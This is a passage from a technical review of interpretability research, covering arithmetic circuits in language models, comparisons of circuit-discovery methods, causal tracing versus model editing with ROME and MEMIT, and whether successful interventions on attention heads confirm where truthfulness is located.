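The swaps with months suggest that Llama-3.1-8B, at least, computes an explicit sum, since it can use a 14 from one kind of question in another. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in MLP layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Separate groups of these neurons encode the sum on circles with different periods, such as 2, 5 or 10. The periods suit base 10 even when the question is about the 12 months.

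The two accounts may therefore describe one process at different levels, in which neurons with simple patterns of activity jointly write a sum in periodic form. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but the features may not fully control the output by themselves, because Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the features' size by 10 to change the answer by setting the position on these circles. The result is also little evidence about other operations, since about 45% of the important neurons for each operation in Nikankin and colleagues' study were unique to it.

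Being sure which variable a shape represents is also hard. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle that seems to represent the last digit may instead represent the product 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, checked for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. They removed related quantities from the activations and measured whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. If it did not, they classed the shape as inherited from another quantity.

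By this standard, 81% of shapes were inherited, across 1,330 combinations of model, operation, layer, quantity and preprocessing. Interventions on inherited shapes changed the output about as often as interventions on the others, so a causal effect does not show which variable the shape belongs to. Only 46 combinations passed all four of the study's tests, which required that the quantity could be decoded, that it had a definite shape, that the shape belonged to the quantity itself, and that the quantity affected the answer. Kumar and colleagues consider this count conservative, and it depends on which related quantities they listed in advance. They also see their results as refining the helix account, since the best-supported shapes included a helix whose radius changes with the number.

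### Several circuits for one behaviour

A researcher may also find different sets of components for the same behaviour. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use their software library, CircuitKIT, to compare six automated methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP estimate the effect of each connection from gradients. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the behaviour remains. IBCircuit learns which components to keep, and CD-T traces the relevant part of each activation forward through the model.

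The patching score is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit gets values from corrupted prompts. The ablation score uses zeros instead. The last column shows how many of each method's 15 top-ranked components belong to a list of 15 heads from the known circuit.

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
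| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

CD-T's circuit scores 0.89 and 1.00, yet none of its top 15 components is a head in the known circuit. Twelve of those 15 are MLP layers, and the known circuit lists only attention heads, so at most three could have overlapped. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 small has two separate circuits for the task.

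The scores are also for the whole circuit, which is much larger than its top 15 components. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same setting kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. If it also kept 70% of GPT-2 small, the circuit would have about 109 of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers. Even a random selection of that size would include about 10 of the 15 known heads, so CD-T's circuit may well contain most of them. The comparison, which used a single random seed, does show that methods can rank different components highest while their circuits score well.

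How good a circuit looks also depends on the score used. EAP-GP's circuit looks perfect by patching but poor by ablation. In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG's circuit for this task scored 1.000 by patching and 0.244 by ablation, and did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. Seth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures together. They attribute ACDC's low scores partly to forcing its circuits to have a fixed number of components.

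Better evidence for multiple explanations comes from networks small enough to search completely. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for toy models and found several that met the usual criteria. The candidates included different circuits and different ways of matching the network to a program. This kind of search is impossible in a large model, so finding one explanation that fits does not show that it is the only one.

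In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, different circuits may each capture part of one mechanism. The 75 circuits they found had different connections but behaved alike, and swapping internal states between runs with rare and common tokens showed that these states were interchangeable. The researchers suggest that when a model has several equivalent routes, a small difference in the inputs can determine which one the search keeps.

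That conclusion also has limits, because their test could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they did not look for specialised features inside components. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections during evaluation, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

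The toy models and the copying circuits both support the practical rule that one extracted circuit is not enough to identify the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting the circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

### What an intervention identifies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain these problems with a distinction from the theory of causality. They separate three kinds of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

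- *Association.* Someone who can predict refusals from a layer's activations may say that refusal can be decoded there. The model may not use that information.
- *Intervention.* Someone who changes the activations and sees more refusals may say that this change causes refusals on prompts like those tested.
- *Counterfactual.* Someone may claim that, on a particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

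Activation patching can show that the patched components are sufficient for a behavior, but not that they are the only mechanism, because other routes could be sufficient too. More than one explanation can fit an experiment's results, and new interventions can rule some of them out. For example, results on ordinary questions about months fit both rotation and addition, but results from swapping activations into addition prompts rule out rotation as the full explanation.

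In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One example is describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. These judgements depend on how one reads words like "encodes", and the researchers attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

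The warning about counterfactuals seems less serious for a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one state changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The harder problems are whether the explanation is unique and whether the result extends to other prompts.

A further weakness of causal abstraction is that the result depends on which maps the researcher allows between activations and variables. Most studies use linear maps, such as the directions found by distributed alignment search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, maps of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the John and Mary task, even though the language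 models had random weights and could not do the task.

A complex map from activations to variables can perform the computation itself. Suppose a network's activations preserve the inputs 6 and 8 but the network never adds them. A sufficiently powerful map could calculate 14 from the activations, label it "the sum", and convert any replacement value into activations that produce the desired output. The test would succeed even though the network has no variable for the sum. Limiting the map to linear functions reduces this risk, but it assumes that the model represents its variables linearly. The random-weights check for located directions also helps here.

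### Three views of localization

Some researchers treat localization as a first step towards an explanation, and the arithmetic studies support this view. Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked GPT-J's MLP neurons with a fast approximation to patching, which reduced the number they had to explain from about 459,000 to 4,587. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 neurons after narrowing the search to one layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues also began with a circuit found by patching, then tested hypotheses about individual neurons that they could not have derived from the circuit alone.

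However, the first step can influence the account that follows. A search for important neurons tends to produce a list of rules for neurons, while a search for shapes in the activations tends to produce an account in terms of shapes. This may be partly why studies of largely the same models produced such different descriptions.

A more sceptical view is that there may be no compact mechanism to find. Circuits in ordinary models often have hundreds of connections, too many to test in every combination. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) asked whether training could make these circuits smaller. The method removes the least important connections, trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining connections, and repeats this as long as performance holds.

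Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits than condensation in 29 of the 32. Poor search methods therefore do not fully explain why circuits are large, and the original models probably spread these behaviours over many connections. On the John and Mary task, condensation left 24 heads, 7 of them without known roles, while a comparable circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of them without known roles.

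A condensed circuit is easier to study, but it belongs to a model with altered weights. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit for John and Mary as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. A large circuit can still have a short explanation. The 28 neurons that add months carry out a program that fits on one line, and thousands of neurons could do the same. Researchers have to test each behaviour separately to find out whether a short program exists.

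Others judge an explanation by its usefulness. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. This avoids disputes about which circuit is the real one. It also guards against relying on good scores on internal measures that have little practical value. Seth and colleagues found, for instance, that a circuit's patching score was a poor guide to how useful the circuit was for pruning a model.

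Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to classifiers that are trained on activations and fail on new kinds of text. Usefulness is a reasonable test for someone who only needs a result on familiar inputs, but an account of the computation is more useful to someone who needs to know when a method will fail.

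We can also use an account to make practical predictions. If Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong because it cannot convert 30 to a month, then further training on addition should help little, and training on the conversion should help more.

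## Choosing where to edit a fact

Model editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a chosen new answer about a single fact, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle, while its other answers stay the same. This requires deciding which weights to change. A common approach, called locate-then-edit, is to find where the model stores the fact, often by causal tracing, and change the weights there.

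Tracing could show which layers are good places to edit in a given model, on average over many facts, or which layer is best for one particular fact. The evidence that it works on average is mixed, and it has been close to useless for particular facts.

### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change one fact by changing one matrix, the second one in an MLP layer. They treat it as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The key k is the set of neuron values at the last token of the subject, and the value v is the output that the matrix W produces from it:

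W k = v

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the key for "Space Needle" and a value that leads to "Paris".

1. *Find the key.* Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron values at the name's last token. The average is k\*.
2. *Find the value.* Use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model keeps its general idea of the subject. The result is v\*. No weights have changed yet.
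3. *Insert the pair.* Update the matrix:

new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Here C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − W k\*) × (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

If the fraction is 0.05 for Pike Place Market, the edit shifts that output by a twentieth of the change it makes for the Space Needle. Of all updates that map k\* to v\*, this one has the smallest squared error on the stored pairs.

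None of these steps uses causal tracing. ROME can edit any MLP layer, so the choice of layer is a separate decision.

### Scoring an edit

An edit can fail in several ways, so researchers score it on at least three kinds of prompt. After the Space Needle edit, they would check:

- *Rewriting* (or efficacy): whether the model answers "Paris" to the original prompt.
- *Paraphrases* (or generalization): whether it still answers "Paris" when the wording changes.
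- *Neighbouring facts* (or specificity, or locality): whether it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for this purpose, a dataset with 21,919 false statements to insert. The table gives their results for 2,000 of these in GPT-J. The first two scores are the percentage of prompts on which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. The third is the percentage of neighbouring prompts on which it still prefers the old answer.

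| Method | Rewriting | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

All three methods score almost perfectly on rewriting. But unrestricted fine-tuning also changes the answer for most neighbouring subjects, and the restricted version fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on all three scores. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layer, because the methods also differ in how they calculate the change.

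### How tracing justified the layer

ROME edits a middle layer and takes its key from the last subject token, and causal tracing guided both choices. To check them in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of token and layer. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where the scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts both peaked in the middle layers, with paraphrases highest at layer 18. Edits at other tokens carried over poorly to paraphrases, spread to neighbouring facts, or both.

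ROME's successor, MEMIT, uses tracing to choose a range of layers to edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* repeated the experiment with frozen MLP outputs in GPT-J. Freezing them greatly reduced the effect of restoring early states but made less difference after layer 8, so the researchers chose layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds a new residual-stream state for layer 8 that produces the desired answer. It then edits the six layers in ascending order so that each supplies an equal share of the change needed to reach that state. Layer 3 supplies a sixth, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on.

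Spreading the change in this way allows many edits at once. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, accuracy was 21.0% on the original questions and 0.9% on unrelated facts. The layers that tracing picked out can evidently hold many edits, but these results do not show how well editing other layers would have worked.

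### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so MEMIT's layers 3–8 are their layers 4–9. ROME could still change such facts by editing layer 6.

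If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.
2. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

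3. They measured the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.
4. They compared the two numbers.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

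The researchers also tried to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect or both. They judged each prediction by its R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for. The layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948. So once they knew which layer ROME had edited, the tracing effect barely improved their prediction of how well the edit had worked.

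They tested whether this happened because the tracing effect is spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere reaches part of the fact. Among the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, adding tracing still raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. The choice of token did not explain the result either, since the effect at the last subject token had no positive correlation at any layer. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

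### Is there enough variation to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, success varies little between edits, which leaves little for tracing results to predict. A low correlation could therefore mean that the test was too easy.

The same ceiling changes the meaning of the 0.947. The published errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all facts and layers. Eight layers with scores of 0.98 and one with a score of 0 would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.31. Most of the 0.947 therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. It is not good evidence that the choice among the other layers matters much for rewriting.

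Hase and colleagues tested four more editing problems, which make the task progressively more like causal tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for which the right answer is "Spain". They used four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning restricted to either one layer or five. The table gives the range of R² across the four methods when layer is the only predictor, and the largest increase in R² from adding tracing results with any method.

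| Problem | Aim of the edit | Layer alone | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
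| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

These results resolve much of the objection, because in many cases the layer left a large share of the variation unexplained and tracing still added little. With MEMIT on Tracing Reversal, for example, the layer accounted for 21% of the variation and tracing added 0.6 percentage points. But R² is a share, so it does not show how much the scores varied in absolute terms. The researchers also tuned the methods to achieve high rewrite scores, which may have kept some of the variation small.

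Paraphrases are a better test because they are harder to get right. When ROME inserted false answers, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.279 for the paraphrase score, and adding the tracing results raised it by 0.024. Even this gain may not help anyone choose a layer, because R² rises whether the relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged ROME's scores for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

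The best result came from fine-tuning five layers for Fact Forcing. The gain of 0.032 is larger than it looks, since it is about 9% of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained, and the relationship was visibly positive at many layers. In the other problems, changing the target answer, or making an answer less likely instead of more likely, made little difference, so the noised subject is probably why editing and tracing results were more closely related in Fact Forcing. The result has little practical use, though, because editors rarely need a model to recognise a landmark from a noised name.

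The ceiling therefore weakens the main experiment, but it does not justify using tracing to choose a layer for each fact. The evidence covers short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn that results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Why edits work at other layers

Hase and colleagues explain the mismatch by pointing out that causal tracing measures where the model's internal states carry information about a fact during a run. Knowing this need not help an editor find where a change in the weights would best alter the answer.

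Edits can succeed far from the traced site. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that this is because information about the subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough change at one layer may override what several others contribute. The paper summarises the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If they are right, it should not matter much which middle layer has a fact's tracing peak, and this is what Hase and colleagues found. But ROME also rewrote facts at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, well outside the middle range.

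Hase and colleagues find their own hypothesis surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect. Both could be right if only neighbouring layers can be swapped without much damage.

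Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. But both MLP and attention layers can show large tracing effects, so Meng and colleagues needed editing experiments to show that MLP layers were the better choice to edit.

The best case for locate-then-edit is therefore that tracing can find a place to edit that works well on average. Someone with a new model and no editing results needs somewhere to start, and tracing led Meng and colleagues to a token and a range of layers that worked. Tracing can be useful in this way even if it cannot show how the best place to edit differs from one fact to another.

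### One layer for every fact

If tracing can't pick the best layer for each fact, an editor may have to use the same layer for all of them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much worse this makes the edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to make each edit at every layer in turn. They then compared the best layer for each edit with the best single layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer.

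The loss from using one layer for every edit was usually small. On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each edit gave a rewriting accuracy of 100% in all three models, while the best single layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, over 99.9% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical statements, where the single layer scored 82.6% instead of 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% instead of 93.0% in Gemma 3. The per-edit figures are an upper limit, because finding the best layer for an edit requires trying them all.

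An editor can also find a good single layer in advance. Datta and colleagues chose one using about 10% of the edits and tested it on the rest. Its rewriting accuracy was usually less than one percentage point below that of the best layer for the test edits, and never more than 4.4 points below.

Layers far apart in a model can work almost equally well for editing a fact, so the "golden layer" may not be a special place in the model. For CounterFact in Gemma 3, the layer chosen using the sample of edits was layer 8, which scored 99.4% on the test edits. Layer 35, the best on those edits, scored 100%. We would expect this if many layers could hold a fact.

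The best layer also depends on the score. These were the best layers for each score on CounterFact, counting from 0:

| Score | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 18 | 35 |
| Paraphrases | 18 | 40 |
| Neighbouring facts | 47 | 0 |
| Questions that follow from the new fact | 15 | 0 |
| Average of all four, after rescaling | 16 | 11 |

Layer 47 is the last layer of GPT-2 XL, and the last layer is where ROME failed in GPT-J. A failed edit tends to leave neighbouring facts unchanged. An edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score for preserving neighbouring facts, so that score alone is not enough to choose a layer.

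Hase and colleagues found another conflict when they measured how well an edited model could still predict descriptions of the subject that it had written before the edit. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, while editing earlier layers tended to give better results on the others.

Questions whose answers follow from the new fact remained difficult no matter which layer was edited. Even with the edit at the best layer, GPT-2 XL answered only 44.5% of them correctly on CounterFact, so choosing a better layer will not solve this by itself.

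### Does tracing find a good layer on average?

Datta and colleagues also compared layers chosen by tracing with layers chosen in other ways. Their own method, Layer Gradient Analysis, uses the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one. For each layer L, it multiplies the two gradients together and adds up the results for a sample of edits:

score of L = sum over edits of (gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new answer)

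It then picks the layer with the highest score, after excluding outliers. The table gives the combined editing score on zsRE. The random score is the mean score for three randomly chosen layers.

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Layer Gradient Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

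Tracing did better than chance in all three models, which supports its use as a rough guide. But three random layers are a weak baseline, and the combined score hides some failures. Gemma 3 got 70.4% of the paraphrases right after an edit at the layer chosen by tracing, compared with 76.9% for the random layers.

Tracing was also much worse than a direct search in some cases. On WikiBio, editing the layer that tracing chose gave a rewriting accuracy of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma 3, which were 14 and 17 percentage points below the best single layer. But tracing's layer had a higher combined score than the gradient method's layer on WikiBio when the researchers edited GPT-2 XL with a different editing method, EMMET.

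### When the tracing and editing curves differ

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares tracing and editing layer by layer in masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of mask tokens and replace them over several steps, rather than writing from left to right, and can use words on both sides of a gap.

Causal tracing nevertheless gave a familiar result in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with the main early effect at the last subject token, in the MLP outputs of the early to middle layers. Park and Jo then adapted MEMIT to edit a window of four layers, which they moved through each model. In LLaDA, windows with larger tracing effects almost always had more successful edits, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. The tracing effect declined after the early to middle layers, but edits continued to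 work over a much broader range of layers.

The low figure is probably not due to inaccurate tracing. Park and Jo also located facts in Dream by using gradients and by disabling MLP layers, and both methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing. A rank correlation can also be low because many layers work about equally well, since it treats tiny differences between them like large ones. The best window in Dream, layers 4–7, was still in the early to middle range, so tracing did not point to a bad site. However, an editor relying on tracing would have wrongly concluded that later layers were unsuitable.

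The 0.98 in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues either. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers and used different facts for tracing and editing, so they did not test whether tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

Even the choice of which token to edit needs checking. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

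An edit can also fail at a good location. In LLaDA, the success rate of MEMIT's edits fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. Park and Jo found that MEMIT had calculated the edit only for a fully masked answer, although the model also has to work from partly completed ones. When they included partly completed answers in the calculation, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73% with the same layers edited.

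### A procedure for choosing the layer

The evidence favours testing layers directly, which need not take longer than tracing. Using one graphics processor and 652 facts, Hase and colleagues took about eight hours to test an editing method at eight layers and about twelve hours to run tracing. Datta and colleagues found that tracing sometimes took as long as testing every layer, and that their gradient method was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than testing them all.

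1. *Set aside some edits for choosing the layer.* Datta and colleagues used about 100 edits for most datasets, and Park and Jo used 500. The edits should resemble the planned ones in subject matter, answer length and number. For example, a layer that Datta and colleagues chose on CounterFact gave 68.1% rewriting accuracy on WikiBio in Gemma 3, compared with 85.2% for one chosen on WikiBio itself.
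2. *Sweep the layers with the editing method you plan to use.* Try single layers for ROME and windows of neighbouring layers for MEMIT. If you plan to make several edits in a row, test them that way too. After ten successive zsRE edits in Gemma 3, the layer chosen by gradients fell to 48.9% rewriting accuracy and the one chosen by tracing to 65.0%, although the gradient choice had been better for single edits.
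3. *Score rewriting, paraphrases and neighbouring facts separately.* Park and Jo ranked windows by rewriting and paraphrases only, because the windows that best preserved neighbouring facts tended to edit too weakly. A reasonable compromise is to discard layers that do poorly on rewriting or paraphrases, then use neighbouring facts to choose among the rest. Add questions that follow from the new fact if the model will have to reason with it.
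4. *Treat tracing as one candidate guide.* If a full sweep is too expensive, test the layers suggested by tracing and by gradients, along with several spread evenly through the model. Tracing can also suggest which token to try first.
5. *Test the chosen layer on new edits.* Report its scores alongside those of the other layers, so that readers can see whether it was clearly better or one of many that worked.

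## Whether a successful intervention confirms a location

Researchers also edit models to check whether they have located a behaviour correctly. If intervening at a candidate location changes the behaviour as expected, they count the location as confirmed. Meng and colleagues used ROME this way to support their tracing results, and Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen papers that relied on similar checks.

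The inference also assumes that the same intervention would fail, or at least do much worse, elsewhere. ROME worked at nearly every layer tested in GPT-J, so its success at layer 6 is little evidence that a fact was stored there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this assumption on a case where the evidence for the location had looked strong.

### A location that looked confirmed

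*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for making models more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads while the model writes. Li and colleagues chose the heads by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property from activations. They gave the model questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with a true or a false answer. They then trained a separate probe for each head to distinguish true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance.

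For each chosen head, the method computes the difference between its average output on true answers and on false ones. It then shifts the head's output in that direction:

new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

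Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). They intervened on the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and, for comparison, on 16 random sets of 16 heads, trying a range of strengths. They scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not do well by declining to answer everything. Interventions on the selected heads scored much higher than interventions on random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

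### Finding the best edit for a set of heads

This comparison has a random control, but it favours the probed heads because the probes and the added vectors come from the same activations. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and the average difference will be mostly noise, so adding that difference will do little. The failure shows that this method yields no useful vector for the head, but another vector might still work.

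Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location, using a training objective called IPO that normally serves to align models with people's preferences. Each training example has a question x, a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻. If π₀ is the original model's probability and π the edited model's, then:

margin = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

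loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

The margin measures how much the probability of the truthful answer has risen relative to that of the untruthful one. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities should rise by a factor of about 2.7. Overshooting the target also increases the loss, which helps limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

They also had to confine the edit to particular heads. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and let W be the matrix that maps them to the residual stream. A rank-one update, the smallest version of a fine-tuning method called LoRA, changes the layer's attention output from W o to:

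W o + (a·o) W b

Training finds the vectors a and b. Each head has its own 128 entries in b, so setting the other heads' entries to zero restricts the edit to the chosen heads. Like the simple intervention, this edit adds a vector, b, but the strength a·o varies with the input.

With no restriction on b, the edited model was almost perfectly truthful and informative, far more so than with the simple intervention. Wang and Veitch used this edit as their benchmark for full fine-tuning, although it made only rank-one updates to the attention output matrices in every layer.

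### Random heads catch up

Optimized edits at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as the benchmark, but optimized edits at the same random sets of heads as before often worked just as well. Success at the probed heads therefore doesn't show that those heads in particular control truthfulness. The tiny p-value reflected a real difference in how the probed and random heads responded to the simple recipe, but that difference largely disappeared with optimized edits.

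Editing sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. To check this, Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and optimized a separate edit for each. Edits to five of the heads matched the benchmark, and none of those five had an accurate probe. Because several unrelated heads work equally well, success at one of them cannot show that the model handles truthfulness there.

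The probed heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it says, but do not regard this as rigorous evidence.

### How much should one success count?

The strength of this kind of evidence can be worked out as a likelihood ratio:

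odds after = odds before × P(success if this is the place) / P(success if it is not)

Edits succeeded at five of 24 random heads, so the denominator is about 0.21. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a success multiplies the odds by at most 24/5, or 4.8. Suppose earlier evidence gave a head a 10% chance of being the right place, which is odds of 1 to 9. A successful edit raises the odds to at most 4.8 to 9, or a probability of 35%. With no earlier evidence about the head, its chance would rise from 1 in 1,024 to at most about 1 in 214. For sets of 16 heads, where nearly any set works, the ratio is close to 1, so a success is almost no evidence.

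These figures are rough because 24 heads is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 40%, so the maximum multiplier is between about 2.5 and 11. Even if all 24 random heads had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 12%, and a cautious researcher could claim a multiplier of only about 8. To claim a multiplier of 100, the researcher would need to test about 300 random heads without a single success.

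Optimized edits are better at ruling out a location than at confirming one. If an optimized edit works 95% of the time at the right location and fails 79% of the time at a wrong one, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.79, which divides the odds that the location is right by about 16.

All of this concerns the claim that the behaviour depends on one particular place. A successful edit at this head is enough to support the weaker claim that editing the head can change the behaviour.

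### Does an optimized edit test the right claim?

An optimized edit might install a new behaviour rather than reveal one the model already has, as a simple edit does. The simple edit adds only a difference that the model already produces between true and false answers. The optimized edit for a single head has 4,224 parameters, which Wang and Veitch fitted to 6,560 pairs of answers. The success of edits to randomly chosen heads may therefore show how easily training can change Alpaca, but not where its existing truthful answers come from.

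This objection weakens one of their conclusions, that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. To support that conclusion, they would need to disable the probed heads and check whether Alpaca still gave the truthful answers it gave before. But the objection does not weaken their main conclusion. If training can install a behaviour almost anywhere, then a trained edit that works at a chosen site is poor evidence about that site. The same applies to ROME, whose edits are also trained.

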